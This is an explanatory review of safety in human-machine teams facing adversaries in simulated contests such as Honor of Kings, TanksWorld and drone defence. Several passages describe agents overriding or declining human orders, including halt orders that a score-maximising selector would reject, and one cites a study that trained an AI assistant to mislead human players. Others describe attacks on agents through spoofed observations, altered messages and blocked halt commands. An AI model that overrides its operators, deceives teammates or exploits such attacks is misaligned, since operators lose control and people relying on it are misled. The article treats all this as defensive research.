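# Safety of human-machine teams in adversarial multi-agent tasks

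## What these teams are and where an adversary can attack them

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other's work and pursue a common goal. In an adversarial task, the team also faces an opponent who tries to make it fail. Researchers study such teams mostly in simulated contests, including capture the flag, tank battles (for example, in the TanksWorld simulator), team video games, air combat and the defence of computer networks. Safety concerns the damage the team does while pursuing its goal, and whether the people in it can notice trouble and step in. Few experiments have combined human participants, trained machines and an active adversary, so much of the evidence comes from studies that lack at least one of them.

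The label also covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings from one type hold for another. Their examples include a program that helps a person check faces at the entrance to a restricted building and one that works with two people to take reconnaissance photographs on an aerial mission.

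In the video game *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five players fight on one map, and a team wins by destroying the other's crystal. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, put one person on a team with four learned agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The person gives orders by dragging a signal button to a spot on a small map. The software turns each signal into a location, an event (such as killing a dragon) and a time limit of 20 seconds, within which human players complete about 80% of such manoeuvres. Each agent estimates the value of the orders it has received, picks one, and keeps to it until the next round of communication.

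Suppose the person sends two agents to the dragon in the north. The opponents have noticed that this person reacts slowly to anything far from their own character, so they attack in the south as soon as the agents leave. Eight seconds after a sound order, following it has become a mistake, but the person is busy with a fight and has not withdrawn it. An agent that always obeys will walk away from the attack, while one that drops an order whenever its own estimate changes will sometimes abandon the person at the dragon. Opponents who discover this second habit can stage a false attack to split the team. Gao and colleagues tested their agents against a fixed team of learned agents that played to win without studying the person. Even against those opponents, agents that chose among orders at random won less often than agents that took no orders.

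Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, treats well-judged refusal as something a good artificial teammate needs. The analogy is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler commands it to. In a scheme Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, the agent has a standing goal, interprets the order, infers the plan behind it and checks whether the plan still fits the goal. If it does not, the agent can ask for clarification, propose another plan or, if necessary, override the order. The scheme works well for orders that have gone out of date, but the check is only as reliable as the agent's information, some of which an adversary may have supplied.

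### How a learned agent gets its behaviour

Most agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the positions and health of the players it can see, and chooses an action. The contest then advances, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

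The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, since a good move may not be rewarded until later. This total is usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

The designers choose what the agent is rewarded for. Gao and colleagues combined individual and team rewards from the game with an extra reward for approaching the location given in an order. Before weighting, the agent gains one point for each unit closer it gets in a step and loses one for each unit it moves away. A reward like this has no term for a bystander or for an operator who wants to take over, so training on it gives the agent no reason to take care of either.

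A learning agent also needs more teammates and opponents than people can supply. In self-play, the agent plays with and against copies of itself, so its practice partners improve as it does. In the last stage of training, Gao and colleagues' agents learned to choose among orders through 24 hours of self-play on a cluster with 70,000 processors and 680 graphics chips.

The drawback of self-play is that copies share habits, so an agent trained only with itself has no experience of a teammate who gives an order and then forgets about it. Self-play can also fail to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article written for the Australian Army, points to counterexamples in games that mix cooperation with conflict. When strategies are not in equilibrium, at least one player can gain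 by changing strategy, and that player may well be the opponent.

### Ways of sharing control

Shared control, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which both people and agents affect what the team does. Some engineers use the term more narrowly. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) limits it to dynamic tasks that the person or the robot could perform alone under ideal circumstances. The paper also identifies a difficulty that every arrangement faces: the person's policy is hidden from the agent, which can only learn about it from the person's actions or answers to questions.

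How much autonomy an agent is given is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a capable agent that has little autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. The paper uses "operator" only for a user who stays in charge throughout. Work on contests uses the word more broadly, for anyone who shares control by acting, commanding, approving or supervising.

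In the simplest arrangement, teammates act side by side, and each controls its own unit. In *Honor of Kings*, four agents that took no orders each controlled one character, and a person controlled the fifth.

Under delegation, the operator sets a goal or plan and the agent chooses the actions that carry it out. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a US Air Force research platform, IMPACT, in which one operator manages several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays", as a sports coach does. Software agents translate the play into tasks for the vehicles. The operator can change any part of a play while it runs, and the system reassigns vehicles to suit. The orders in *Honor of Kings* are also a loose form of delegation, since the person gives the agent a location and the agent decides what to do there.

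In approval before action, a person must approve the machine's proposal before it is carried out. For example, a network-defence agent might propose disconnecting a computer that looks infected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, uses the common phrase "in the loop" for the person's role. An attacker can exploit the delay while the machine waits for approval, or overwhelm the approver with cases.

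With supervision and override, the agent acts without asking while a person "on the loop" watches and can replace its actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires for this role that somebody authorise the range of permitted actions in advance, that those actions be reversible and limited in their consequences, and that the supervisor be able to veto or halt them in real time. In the simulator used in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, learned agents face enemy drones near an airport, and human operators can take control of one or more defending drones. In a user study, correcting the agents' policy took people less effort than full control did, but this finding about workload does not show whether the same people would have caught a deception.

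Blended control merges the human's and the machine's inputs into a single action. Suppose a wheelchair user steers 20 degrees to the left while the controller steers straight ahead. If the user's input has a weight of 0.7, a simple weighted average turns the chair 14 degrees to the left. *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2018) mentions work on wheelchairs, cars and aircraft, and pursues a method for adjusting the balance of authority between human and machine during use.

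One team may use several of these arrangements in the same mission. IMPACT, for example, lets the operator call plays but can also let agents respond automatically to agreed triggers. Anyone analysing such a team therefore has to establish who controls each decision and when.

### Why an adversary changes teamwork

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one of every thousand situations. Its team will encounter the error about that often if situations arise by chance, but an opponent who has found the bad situation can try to create it in every match, preferably while the operator is looking elsewhere. The error rate from testing then no longer predicts much, even though the agent has not changed.

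Computer security researchers have long distinguished random faults from deliberate attacks. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared work on systems under attack to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted that machine with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random faults. Many techniques make programs reliable despite random faults, but they do not deal with an adversary who looks for a fault and chooses when to use it.

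A learned agent can commit what *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is treating the deliberate acts of others, such as an adversary, as if they were part of nature. Finding the shortest path to an objective involves only one decision-maker, but the safest path depends on what an adversary will do to each route, including the one the team seems likely to choose.

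Good teamwork can even help the opponent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists a shared mental model among the foundations of a team. This is a common understanding of the task and of each member's role. It lets teammates anticipate one another, but an opponent who watches for long enough may learn to anticipate them too.

### Three positions for an adversary

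An adversary can compete against the team, interfere with the data and messages it depends on, or work from inside it. Each kind of attack leaves different traces for the operator to find.

An opponent in the contest is usually the most visible adversary. The person can watch its moves, as far as the game reveals them, but cannot see its intentions or what it has learned about the team. The opponent also doesn't need to break into anything. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which one program learned to mislead another only through its actions, without access to the victim's observations or rewards. Those experiments had learned agents on both sides and no people. An operator supervising such a victim would see it do something foolish, with no obvious sign that the opponent had provoked it.

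Interference with data and messages is harder to spot, because the operator's screen may draw on the same information as the agents, showing a plausible map but not the original readings. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to tamper with observations. The adversary can intercept them in transit, so it sees the true readings before altering them, or it can spoof a sensor, such as a satellite-navigation receiver, without seeing what the sensor would have reported. The adversary has no access to the agents' policies in either case. An adversary can also alter messages between agents, and *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) examines how it chooses which messages to alter, and when, while trying to avoid detection. Both papers concern teams of agents without human members.

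Attackers can exploit timing here, as they could with the stale order. Anderson and Needham describe a protocol in which a trusted server passes on encryption keys and stamps each one with the current time. An attacker could keep an old key looking fresh by repeatedly sending it back to the server. Attackers can also block messages. Satellite broadcasters sent a signal over the air to cancel the cards of customers who had stopped paying, and pirates fitted the decoders with a chip that blocked it. An attacker could likewise block an operator's command to halt an agent, and the operator's screen may show that the command was sent but not whether it arrived.

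An adversary inside the team is a compromised teammate, meaning a person or machine that works for the other side or acts on data the other side has falsified. The operator sees this teammate's advice, actions and past record, but not whose goal it serves. Poor results alone do not prove that a teammate is compromised, since *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* showed experimentally that even one teammate acting at random could sharply raise a team's failure rate. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, a position paper without experiments, note that an agent may have to treat a hostile partner differently from an unskilled one. An unskilled partner may improve with help, but a hostile one can exploit it. A hostile partner also has reason to perform well until a critical moment. For example,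 Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, trained an AI assistant to choose when to mislead a human trivia team by modelling the players' trust.

### Trust and reliance, winning and safety

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with a machine's advice or actions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the evidence for distinguishing the two and observe that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, an operator with six drones and no time to check any of them would report doubt on a questionnaire, even though the log would show that they accepted every recommendation.

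Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Agreement rates don't measure this ability. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without catching a single error. This is a poor defence against an adversary, who will try to make the system wrong more often. Of the 22 studies that met Raees and Papangelis's criteria, 20 used novices, and most concerned education, business or leisure. The studies are therefore more useful for choosing how to measure reliance in adversarial tasks than for predicting what those measurements will be.

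Similarly, a team can win without being safe. It can win a tank battle but cause collateral harm by destroying neutral vehicles it had no need to hit. It can also win while its agents act too fast for the operator to stop them. The win rate does not necessarily reflect either problem.

An adversary can widen this gap on purpose. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on agents trained with a safety cost as well as a reward. The attack first selects damaging actions for the agents it targets, then computes small changes to their observations that lead their policies to take those actions. One variant favours actions that keep the predicted task reward high. This makes the attack harder to notice, and an operator who watched only the score would have little reason to intervene.

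## Choosing a simulated contest and scoring harm

A contest can reveal a gap between winning and safety only if players can win unsafely. Chess, for example, has no bystanders to harm. To test safety as well as strength, a contest needs an active opponent and partial information, since players who can see everything have little use for a teammate's warning. Some teammates should be people, or programs that imitate people, because self-play alone does not prepare agents for human habits. The contest must also include neutral parties that can be harmed, or careful and careless play will earn the same result. Testers also need settings they can change after training, such as the number of neutral vehicles, to check whether agents stay careful in conditions they have not practised.

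### TanksWorld

Rivera, Lyons and colleagues (2020) built TanksWorld, a simulator with all these features, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They created it partly because earlier safety tests, such as DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, had only one AI-controlled entity in each scenario, so researchers could not use them to study teams.

The project's code page, AI Arena's *AI Safety Challenge (TanksWorld)*, describes two teams of five tanks fighting in a closed square arena about 100 feet across, with obstacles in new positions each match. A shell damages any tank near where it explodes, including the one that fired it. Two neutral tanks wander at random and cannot shoot.

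Each tank receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels with four channels, or layers, showing allies, visible enemies, neutral tanks and obstacles. The simulator shifts and turns the image so that everything appears relative to the tank's position and heading. The tank's policy then returns three numbers between −1 and 1. The first drives the tank forwards or backwards, the second turns it, and the third fires the gun if it is above zero.

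Tanks share enemy sightings with allies within communication range. If Blue 1 is too far from Red 2 to see it, but Blue 2 is within range of both, Red 2 still appears on Blue 1's map. If Blue 2 is then destroyed, Blue 1 may lose track of Red 2. Reports can also pass along a chain of allies, so a team does best when its tanks stay close enough to communicate but far enough apart to watch a wide area. Testers can shorten the communication range after training to imitate unreliable radios.

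TanksWorld's map always shows neutral tanks in their own channel, so an agent never has to work out whether a vehicle is hostile. The environment can therefore measure harm from stray or reckless shots, but not from mistaken identity.

Rivera and colleagues created human-like teammates with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the choices people made in recorded games. These surrogate teammates stand in for people during training or testing, and can have different levels of skill. How well a clone plays depends heavily on which choices it copies. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 demonstrations of a simulated capture-the-flag game between boats. A network that copied the person's choice of manoeuvre, such as "attack" or "guard", won 99 of 100 games against a standard program, while one that copied the steering from the same demonstrations won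 2. Winning 99 games does not establish that the clone plays like a person, because a surrogate teammate should also reproduce human mistakes.

### Weighted scores and hard limits

TanksWorld reports each tank's allied, neutral and enemy kills separately, and researchers decide how to combine them. Rivera and colleagues give one possible scheme, in which a tank gains a point for each enemy it destroys and loses a point for destroying an ally or a neutral tank or for dying itself. With five tanks on each side and two neutral tanks, the best possible score is 5. The worst is −7, for a tank that destroys all four allies and both neutral tanks, destroys no enemies, and dies.

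Under this scheme, a tank that destroys four enemies and one neutral tank scores 4 − 1 = 3. A tank that destroys three enemies and harms no other tanks also scores 3, so training on this score does not favor the second result. If the penalty for destroying a neutral tank rises to 3, the first tank scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the second still scores 3.

Even with the higher penalty, an agent can make up for a neutral kill by destroying more enemies. Five enemy kills and one neutral kill now score 2, which beats a single enemy kill with no harm. A penalty of 6 would push any result with a neutral kill below zero, but an agent that maximises its average score would still take risks. A shot that is certain to destroy an enemy and has a 10% chance of destroying a neutral tank is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points on average, so the agent fires. Raising the penalty further makes the agent more cautious overall,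 even about shots its operator would want it to take.

Rivera and colleagues also point out that people may tolerate some property damage but prefer less, and refuse to accept more than a certain amount. A fixed penalty per building cannot represent this, because the tenth damaged building adds the same penalty as the first.

Equal total rewards can also hide large differences in conduct. In experiments with the shooting game VizDoom, *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared agents whose final policies earned the same expected reward and found that those given a larger penalty committed far fewer safety violations during training.

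Designers can set a hard limit on harm instead of including it in the sum. One kind of limit applies to averages. Designers look for the policy that kills the most enemies while keeping neutral kills below a set rate. A stricter kind applies to each action. For example, a shield is a separate check that blocks any action by an agent that would break a stated safety rule. In TanksWorld, a shield might block any shot likely to explode near a neutral tank.

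*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between real robot boats in which every entry had to run two safety behaviours at all times, whatever its strategy or score. One slowly brought back a boat that had left the field. The other stopped a boat that came too close to another, so that people with remote controls could separate them.

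But an opponent can exploit such rules. One entry in the contest tried to force evasive opponents out of bounds, where the safety behaviour would slow them down, and then capture their flag. An enemy in TanksWorld could shelter beside a neutral tank if it learned that the other team would never fire there. The limit would still protect the neutral tank, but testers need to know how much it weakens the team against an opponent who has noticed it.

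Agents may also come to depend on a shield. In a contest between two snakes, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents trained with a shield played better than an agent trained without one. But when the researchers ran the policies with no shield, the agent trained without one was better at avoiding safety violations, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for each blocked action. An agent's good safety record with a shield is therefore poor evidence of how safely it will act if the shield fails.

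*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) builds the safety limit into the training environment. Each of two competing robots proposes an action, a safety filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulator carries out the corrected version. The reward contains no extra term for safety, so the policy learns to win within the limit from the results of its actions. This training may give the policy little incentive to avoid unsafe actions on its own, so the filter has to stay on when the robot is in use.

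A hard limit is better when no number of victories would justify the harm, provided that the software can recognise the forbidden act in time and switch to a safe alternative. The boats could stop, for example, but an aircraft in flight usually cannot. A weighted score suits harms that people would accept in small amounts. Either way, testers should publish the separate counts, since nobody can recover them from the total.

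### What became of TanksWorld

*The AI Arena* (Staley, Rivera and Llorens, 2021) used TanksWorld to test whether agents learn better when the penalty for safety violations grows gradually. Five tanks sharing one policy trained against four enemy teams at once: one stationary, one random, one passive and one aggressive. None of the enemies learned during the experiment. The penalty rose from 0 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05 over 4 million training steps. For comparison, another team trained with a penalty of 0.3 from the start.

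The team with the fixed penalty levelled off at a combined score just below zero, while the team with the rising penalty did better. Tanks facing the full penalty from the start may have learned to hold their fire before they learned to aim. Staley and colleagues reported only the combined score, even though the simulator supplies separate counts. As in the worked example above, that score doesn't show whether the higher-scoring team harmed fewer neutral tanks or destroyed more enemies.

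The experiment had no human players, and apparently no published TanksWorld experiment has included any. Rivera and colleagues planned a public competition, and the code page links to rules and submission guidelines, but there is no sign that it took place. Johns Hopkins APL (2021) announced a different contest, Operation Protovision, in which eight organisations were to work on networked weapons for the US Air Force.

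### What other contests can show

| Contest | People in reported games | Opponent | Treatment of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanksWorld | None; surrogate teammates available | Teams with fixed policies | Separate counts of allied, neutral and enemy kills |
| Cogment drone defence | People directing a team of drones | One intruding drone | No count of harm to neutral parties |
| Maritime capture the flag | Two per team until 2019; none in 2023 | Rule-based and learned boats | Mandatory safety behaviours outside the score |
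| Attack-graph game | 80 people, each defending alone | An attacker that learns during the game | Share of data protected, which is also the measure of success |
| Mindgame wargame | Service members, civilian officials and contractors | An AI that adapts its strategy | No harm measure announced |

None of these contests has yet produced results for teams of people and learned agents with harm to bystanders counted separately. *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs* (El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) describes Cogment, a platform that supports such teams. In the paper's simulation, five drones protect a restricted zone from an intruder. An operator can click on the map to give any drone a waypoint, and the software can rank several controllers for one drone so that a person's command replaces the agent's. Testers can also choose whether drones share what their sensors detect. The airport-defence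 study in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* also ran on Cogment.

In the reported trials, learned agents stopped the intruder about 90% of the time, a hand-written program 60%, and people about 63%. The interface takes time to learn, so inexperience may partly explain the human result. The trials tested agents and people separately, so they cannot establish the team gain, which is the team's result minus the better of the results for agents alone and people alone. The success rates also do not measure collateral harm. The defending drones carry electromagnetic pulse devices, and a pulse that stopped the intruder would count as a success even if it also brought down a passing aircraft.

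The attack-graph game has plenty of human data, but its score has a different problem. An attack graph maps the weak points in a computer network and the routes between them. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) used a version in which a defender chooses one of six nodes to protect in each of 40 rounds while a learning attacker chooses one to attack. The defender loses data only if the attacker picks an unprotected node. Half of the 80 participants also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker.

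Even bad defenders score well in this game. If both sides chose nodes at random, attacks would succeed in five rounds out of six, and the defender would lose a sixth of the data on average in each successful attack. The defender would therefore protect 1 − 5/36 of the data, or about 0.861. People with forecasts averaged 0.859 and people without them 0.853, a difference too small to be reliable. The scale makes it hard to tell good defenders from bad ones, but people may still have done better than chance, because the attacker played less randomly as it learned.

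The average also mixes two kinds of test. The attacker acted at random about two-thirds of the time in the first ten rounds, but only 8% of the time in the last ten. Automated defenders were ahead in rounds 11 to 20, and people were ahead in the other stages. The gaps were small, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Still, anyone testing a team against an opponent that learns should report the results by stage, because the final rounds best indicate how the team will fare once the opponent has had time to practise.

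The score also does not show a habit in people's choices. They chose the same node again 27% to 36% of the time after a successful defence, depending on whether they had forecasts, but only 8% to 13% after a failure. Automated defenders had no comparable habit. An attacker who noticed people's habit could use it to predict where they would go next.

Tests with boats on real water can expose failures that a simulator misses. In Crowley and colleagues' tests, a policy that had won 99 of 100 simulated games won one game, lost one and tied one on the Charles River, where the current repeatedly pushed its attacking boat out of bounds. Three games are too few to estimate a win rate but enough to reveal this problem. In the 2023 contest that Beason and colleagues describe, teams of rule-based boats averaged 8 points a game, while teams running learned policies averaged less than 1. The boats with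 learned policies tended to guard their own flag or keep to the edges of the field, where wind and waves pushed several of them out of bounds.

Those games had no human players. In earlier contests on the same test bed, which were used to study trust and levels of autonomy, each team had two people in motorised kayaks and two robots. More recent work has concentrated on the robots. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), for example, reports a three-a-side contest at West Point against learned opponents that had entered a 2024 competition.

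A US military wargame may be the largest new source of evidence on people facing a capable AI opponent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that players will face an AI from the company Strategy Robot in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI adapts during a game and does not follow a script. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results have appeared yet. A language model will help participants review their decisions afterwards. Because participants will play against the AI and not beside it, the tournament could show how people cope with an adaptive adversary, but not how they would share control with an artificial teammate while facing one.

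## Dividing the task by unit or by level of command

Once designers have a contest and a way to score it, they must decide which choices to give to people and which to agents. They can divide the task by unit, so each member of the team controls one boat, tank or character and makes every decision for it. Or they can divide it by level of command, so a person chooses plans and agents carry them out.

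Division by unit needs little communication, so the boats can keep playing if an opponent jams the radio. It is also usually easy to tell afterwards who made a bad decision. But the person has to steer and shoot at the speed of the machines, and the team is weaker if an agent would have handled that person's unit better.

Dividing the task by level of command gives people the slower decisions. Gao and colleagues report that existing *Honor of Kings* agents could handle a single character better than the top 1% of players, but that their strategies were fixed and quite unlike those of people, which is a reason to expect this division to suit the game. The disadvantage is that the team depends on orders arriving intact and making sense. One bad order can move the whole team, so an opponent can mislead every agent by deceiving only the commander.

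### Calling plays in RoboFlag

Some of the earliest evidence on command by plan comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Participants could send robots to points on the map, call automated "plays", or do both. The robots followed programmed behaviours, so these experiments included no learned agents.

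The interface was a simple form of Playbook. Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot*, describes Playbook as a team's book of approved plays that gives operators and agents a common language. Approval matters for safety because people can examine a short list of plays before a mission, but they can't examine everything a learned agent might decide. However, an opponent would also find a short list easier to learn.

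In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. Having both may have helped because plays save time in familiar situations and manual control helps when the opponent does something no play covers.

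The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. Choosing how to command also takes attention, and people may have had none to spare with eight robots. This result is evidence that more options do not always help.

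Perceptronics Solutions (2007) reported that few experiments had yet studied people supervising unmanned vehicles, particularly with automated support. The robots in RoboFlag did what the operator told them, so those experiments could not show what happens when an agent judges an order for itself.

### How an order reaches an agent in *Honor of Kings*

Gao and colleagues' system combines the two divisions. The person plays one character and also sends orders to the agents. Each order contains a location (one of 144 squares on the map), an event (an action directed at one of 103 units, such as a particular monster or tower), and a time limit, which is always 20 seconds.

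A hand-written function extracts the location and event from a player's signal, and the system sends the resulting order to the whole team.

The agents also generate their own orders, using a network that Gao and colleagues trained on recorded games by players in the top 1%. The network learned to predict, from the situation at a given moment, where the player would be 20 seconds later and what the player would be doing. It therefore proposes what an expert would probably do next. A person on the team receives some of these proposals as signals and may follow or ignore them.

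A second network turns an order into movements and attacks. It started as WuKong, an existing agent that could beat strong human players, and was trained further with the reward for approaching the ordered location. The network uses the location in a person's order but not the event. On arrival, it takes the action it estimates to be best, so an agent that accepts an order to kill the dragon will go to the dragon but may fight an enemy there instead.

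The selector, a third network, decides which order the agent follows. It estimates how much reward each order would bring, using this sum for one 20-second period:

R = (reward before arrival) + β × (reward after arrival)

Gao and colleagues set β to 2 because reaching a place matters less than what the agent achieves there. The selector adds the estimated rewards from later periods, giving less weight to more distant ones, and the agent takes the order with the highest total.

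Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring later periods, that going to the dragon would bring 0.1 points on the way and 1.5 after arrival, while clearing nearby enemy soldiers would bring 0.8 and 0.9. The plain totals are 1.6 for the dragon and 1.7 for the soldiers. With β at 2, which doubles the points after arrival, the dragon scores 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.1 and the soldiers score 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, so the agent goes to the dragon.

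The rewards in this sum come from the game, for things like gold, kills and damage to towers. The selector's estimate excludes the extra reward for approaching an ordered location, which helped train the second network. When choosing, the agent therefore judges an order only by the game rewards it is likely to bring, and gives no extra weight to the fact that a person sent it.

### What selection adds and what random obedience costs

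To test the system, Gao and colleagues recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played with three kinds of agent without knowing which was which. One kind ignored orders and followed its own plans, another picked at random from the orders available to it, and the third used the selector. The opposing team always consisted of five agents that ignored orders.

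| Agents on the team | One average player, four agents | One skilled player, four agents | Two skilled players, three agents | Three skilled players, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored orders | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Followed orders at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Selected orders | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

*Win rates against the fixed team of agents. "Average" players were in the top 30%.*

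In the top row, the team divides the task purely by unit. Five agents that ignore orders should beat five identical agents about half the time. Replacing one agent on the team with a skilled player reduced the win rate to 42%, and replacing three reduced it to 8%. Replacing one with an average player reduced it to 23%.

Selection raised the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in every column. Random obedience lowered it by 14 points for one skilled player and by 18 for one average player, which eliminated more than three-quarters of the latter team's wins. With three skilled players the drop was only 5 points, but that team's win rate was already low.

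Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The 15 skilled players each played 20 matches with four agents, or 300 matches in total. If these were divided equally among the three kinds of agent, each win rate is based on about 100 matches. The difference between 42% and 54% is then less than two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. The difference between 28% and 54% is nearly four standard errors, and selective agents did best in all four columns.

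The 12-point gain over agents that ignored orders also has more than one possible cause. Selective agents sent proposals to their human teammates, and skilled players followed 78.5% of them. The agents that ignored orders sent no proposals. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people taking good advice, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of agents following good orders.

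The experiment also does not show that adding a person made the machines stronger. In a separate test without people, five selective agents won 57.8% of 600 matches against WuKong, which is about as strong as the fixed opponent. One skilled player with four selective agents won 54%. The conditions differed, however, because agents in the test without people could send orders to one another, and the researchers slowed the agents' reactions for the matches with people.

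Skilled players rated how sensibly the agents responded to orders on a five-point scale, giving random agents 2.5 and agents that ignored orders 2.2. The order reversed in their overall ratings, where random agents scored 1.2 and agents that ignored orders scored 2.5. Selective agents scored above 4 on both questions. Players apparently preferred a teammate that ignored them to one that paid attention but lost them the match.

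### Orders an agent may decline

Besides random obedience, Gao and colleagues tested near-complete obedience by increasing the weight of the reward for reaching an ordered location until agents completed nearly every order. The win rate fell sharply because the ordered action was not always the best one and sometimes got the agent killed. The orders came from the agents' own planning network, so human mistakes did not cause the drop. The researchers settled on a weight at which agents completed 82% of orders, close to the human rate.

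There is thus a good case for letting agents decline some orders. Selective agents followed 73% of orders from skilled players and 61% of those from average players. Average players followed 72% of one another's orders, so an average player had less influence over the agents than over a human teammate of similar ability.

Refusals make planning harder. If a manoeuvre needed two agents and each independently accepted a skilled player's order 73% of the time, both would go only 53% of the time. In practice their decisions are probably linked, because the agents use the same selector and see related situations, but the player still cannot count on either agent. The system's messages carry plans, and there is no separate message for refusing one, so a player who sees an agent walk away has to guess whether it rejected the order, accepted a better one or changed the event on arrival.

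Orders about things the reward leaves out are the greater danger. A selector trained on the game's rewards can reasonably judge whether attacking the dragon will increase its reward. It has no basis for judging an order to keep away from a civilian vehicle, because harming the vehicle does not reduce its reward. Following such an order would only lose points, so a capable selector would tend to reject it. Better training on the same rewards would make the rejection more consistent.

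This suggests a way to decide which orders an agent should be free to refuse. If the operator and the agent disagree about how to win, and the agent has good information, refusal can help the team. If the order protects something that the agent's reward does not measure, the agent should obey. Most orders to halt, hold fire or stay out of an area are of this second kind. The format in *Honor of Kings* specifies only where to go and what to do there, so it could not easily express an order to stay out of an area.

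The strongest objection is that an adversary can abuse a command that agents must obey. Someone who forges a halt order can stop the whole team at a critical moment, and an operator under pressure may halt an agent that was about to prevent a disaster. Obedience can also cause harm, as Mirsky's example of a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic shows. But these objections mainly support authenticating orders and choosing safe ways to stop, and give little reason to let a score-maximising selector decide whether to obey a halt. Training agents to serve the human player's own goals might reduce the disagreement, but the team would still need a reliable halt.

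An opponent may also be able to manipulate agents that have discretion to refuse orders, by staging a tempting target that raises the estimated value of a bad plan above that of a sound order. The opponents in Gao and colleagues' study did not try this, so the win rates don't show how often agents would refuse good orders against someone who did. A tester should count wrong refusals and wrong acceptances separately, because a change that reduces one may well increase the other.

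### Taking over single drones at an airport

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, control can shift between an operator and learned agents during play. As in the Cogment trials, five drones defend a restricted zone against one intruder, and an operator's waypoint overrides the agent flying a drone. When no waypoints remain, the agent resumes control. The operator can therefore direct one drone and leave the other four to the agents.

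The study used an easier version of the task, in which the intruder flew through three fixed waypoints, and a harder one, in which it flew through a single waypoint chosen at random. Success rates in the easier version were almost the same as in the Cogment trials. In the harder version, people who directed all the drones themselves stopped the intruder in 64% of games, compared with 53% for a hand-written program and about 80% for learned agents.

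Thirty people agreed to take part, but only 11 provided demonstrations and completed the survey. Most had no experience with drones or defence. In the harder version, they first played 30 to 40 games in which they controlled every drone, and then another 30 to 40 in which they corrected trained agents that flew the drones. After each round they completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, using 21-point scales.

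Participants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting agents than when controlling the drones, and they felt more successful. Physical demand did not differ reliably. The differences are large for such a small group, but the design makes them hard to interpret. Everyone controlled the drones first and corrected agents second, so practice could have made the second round easier. The questions asked people to compare each round with the previous one, which makes little sense for the first round. Participants could also pause the simulation or change its speed, which an operator facing a real intruder could not do.

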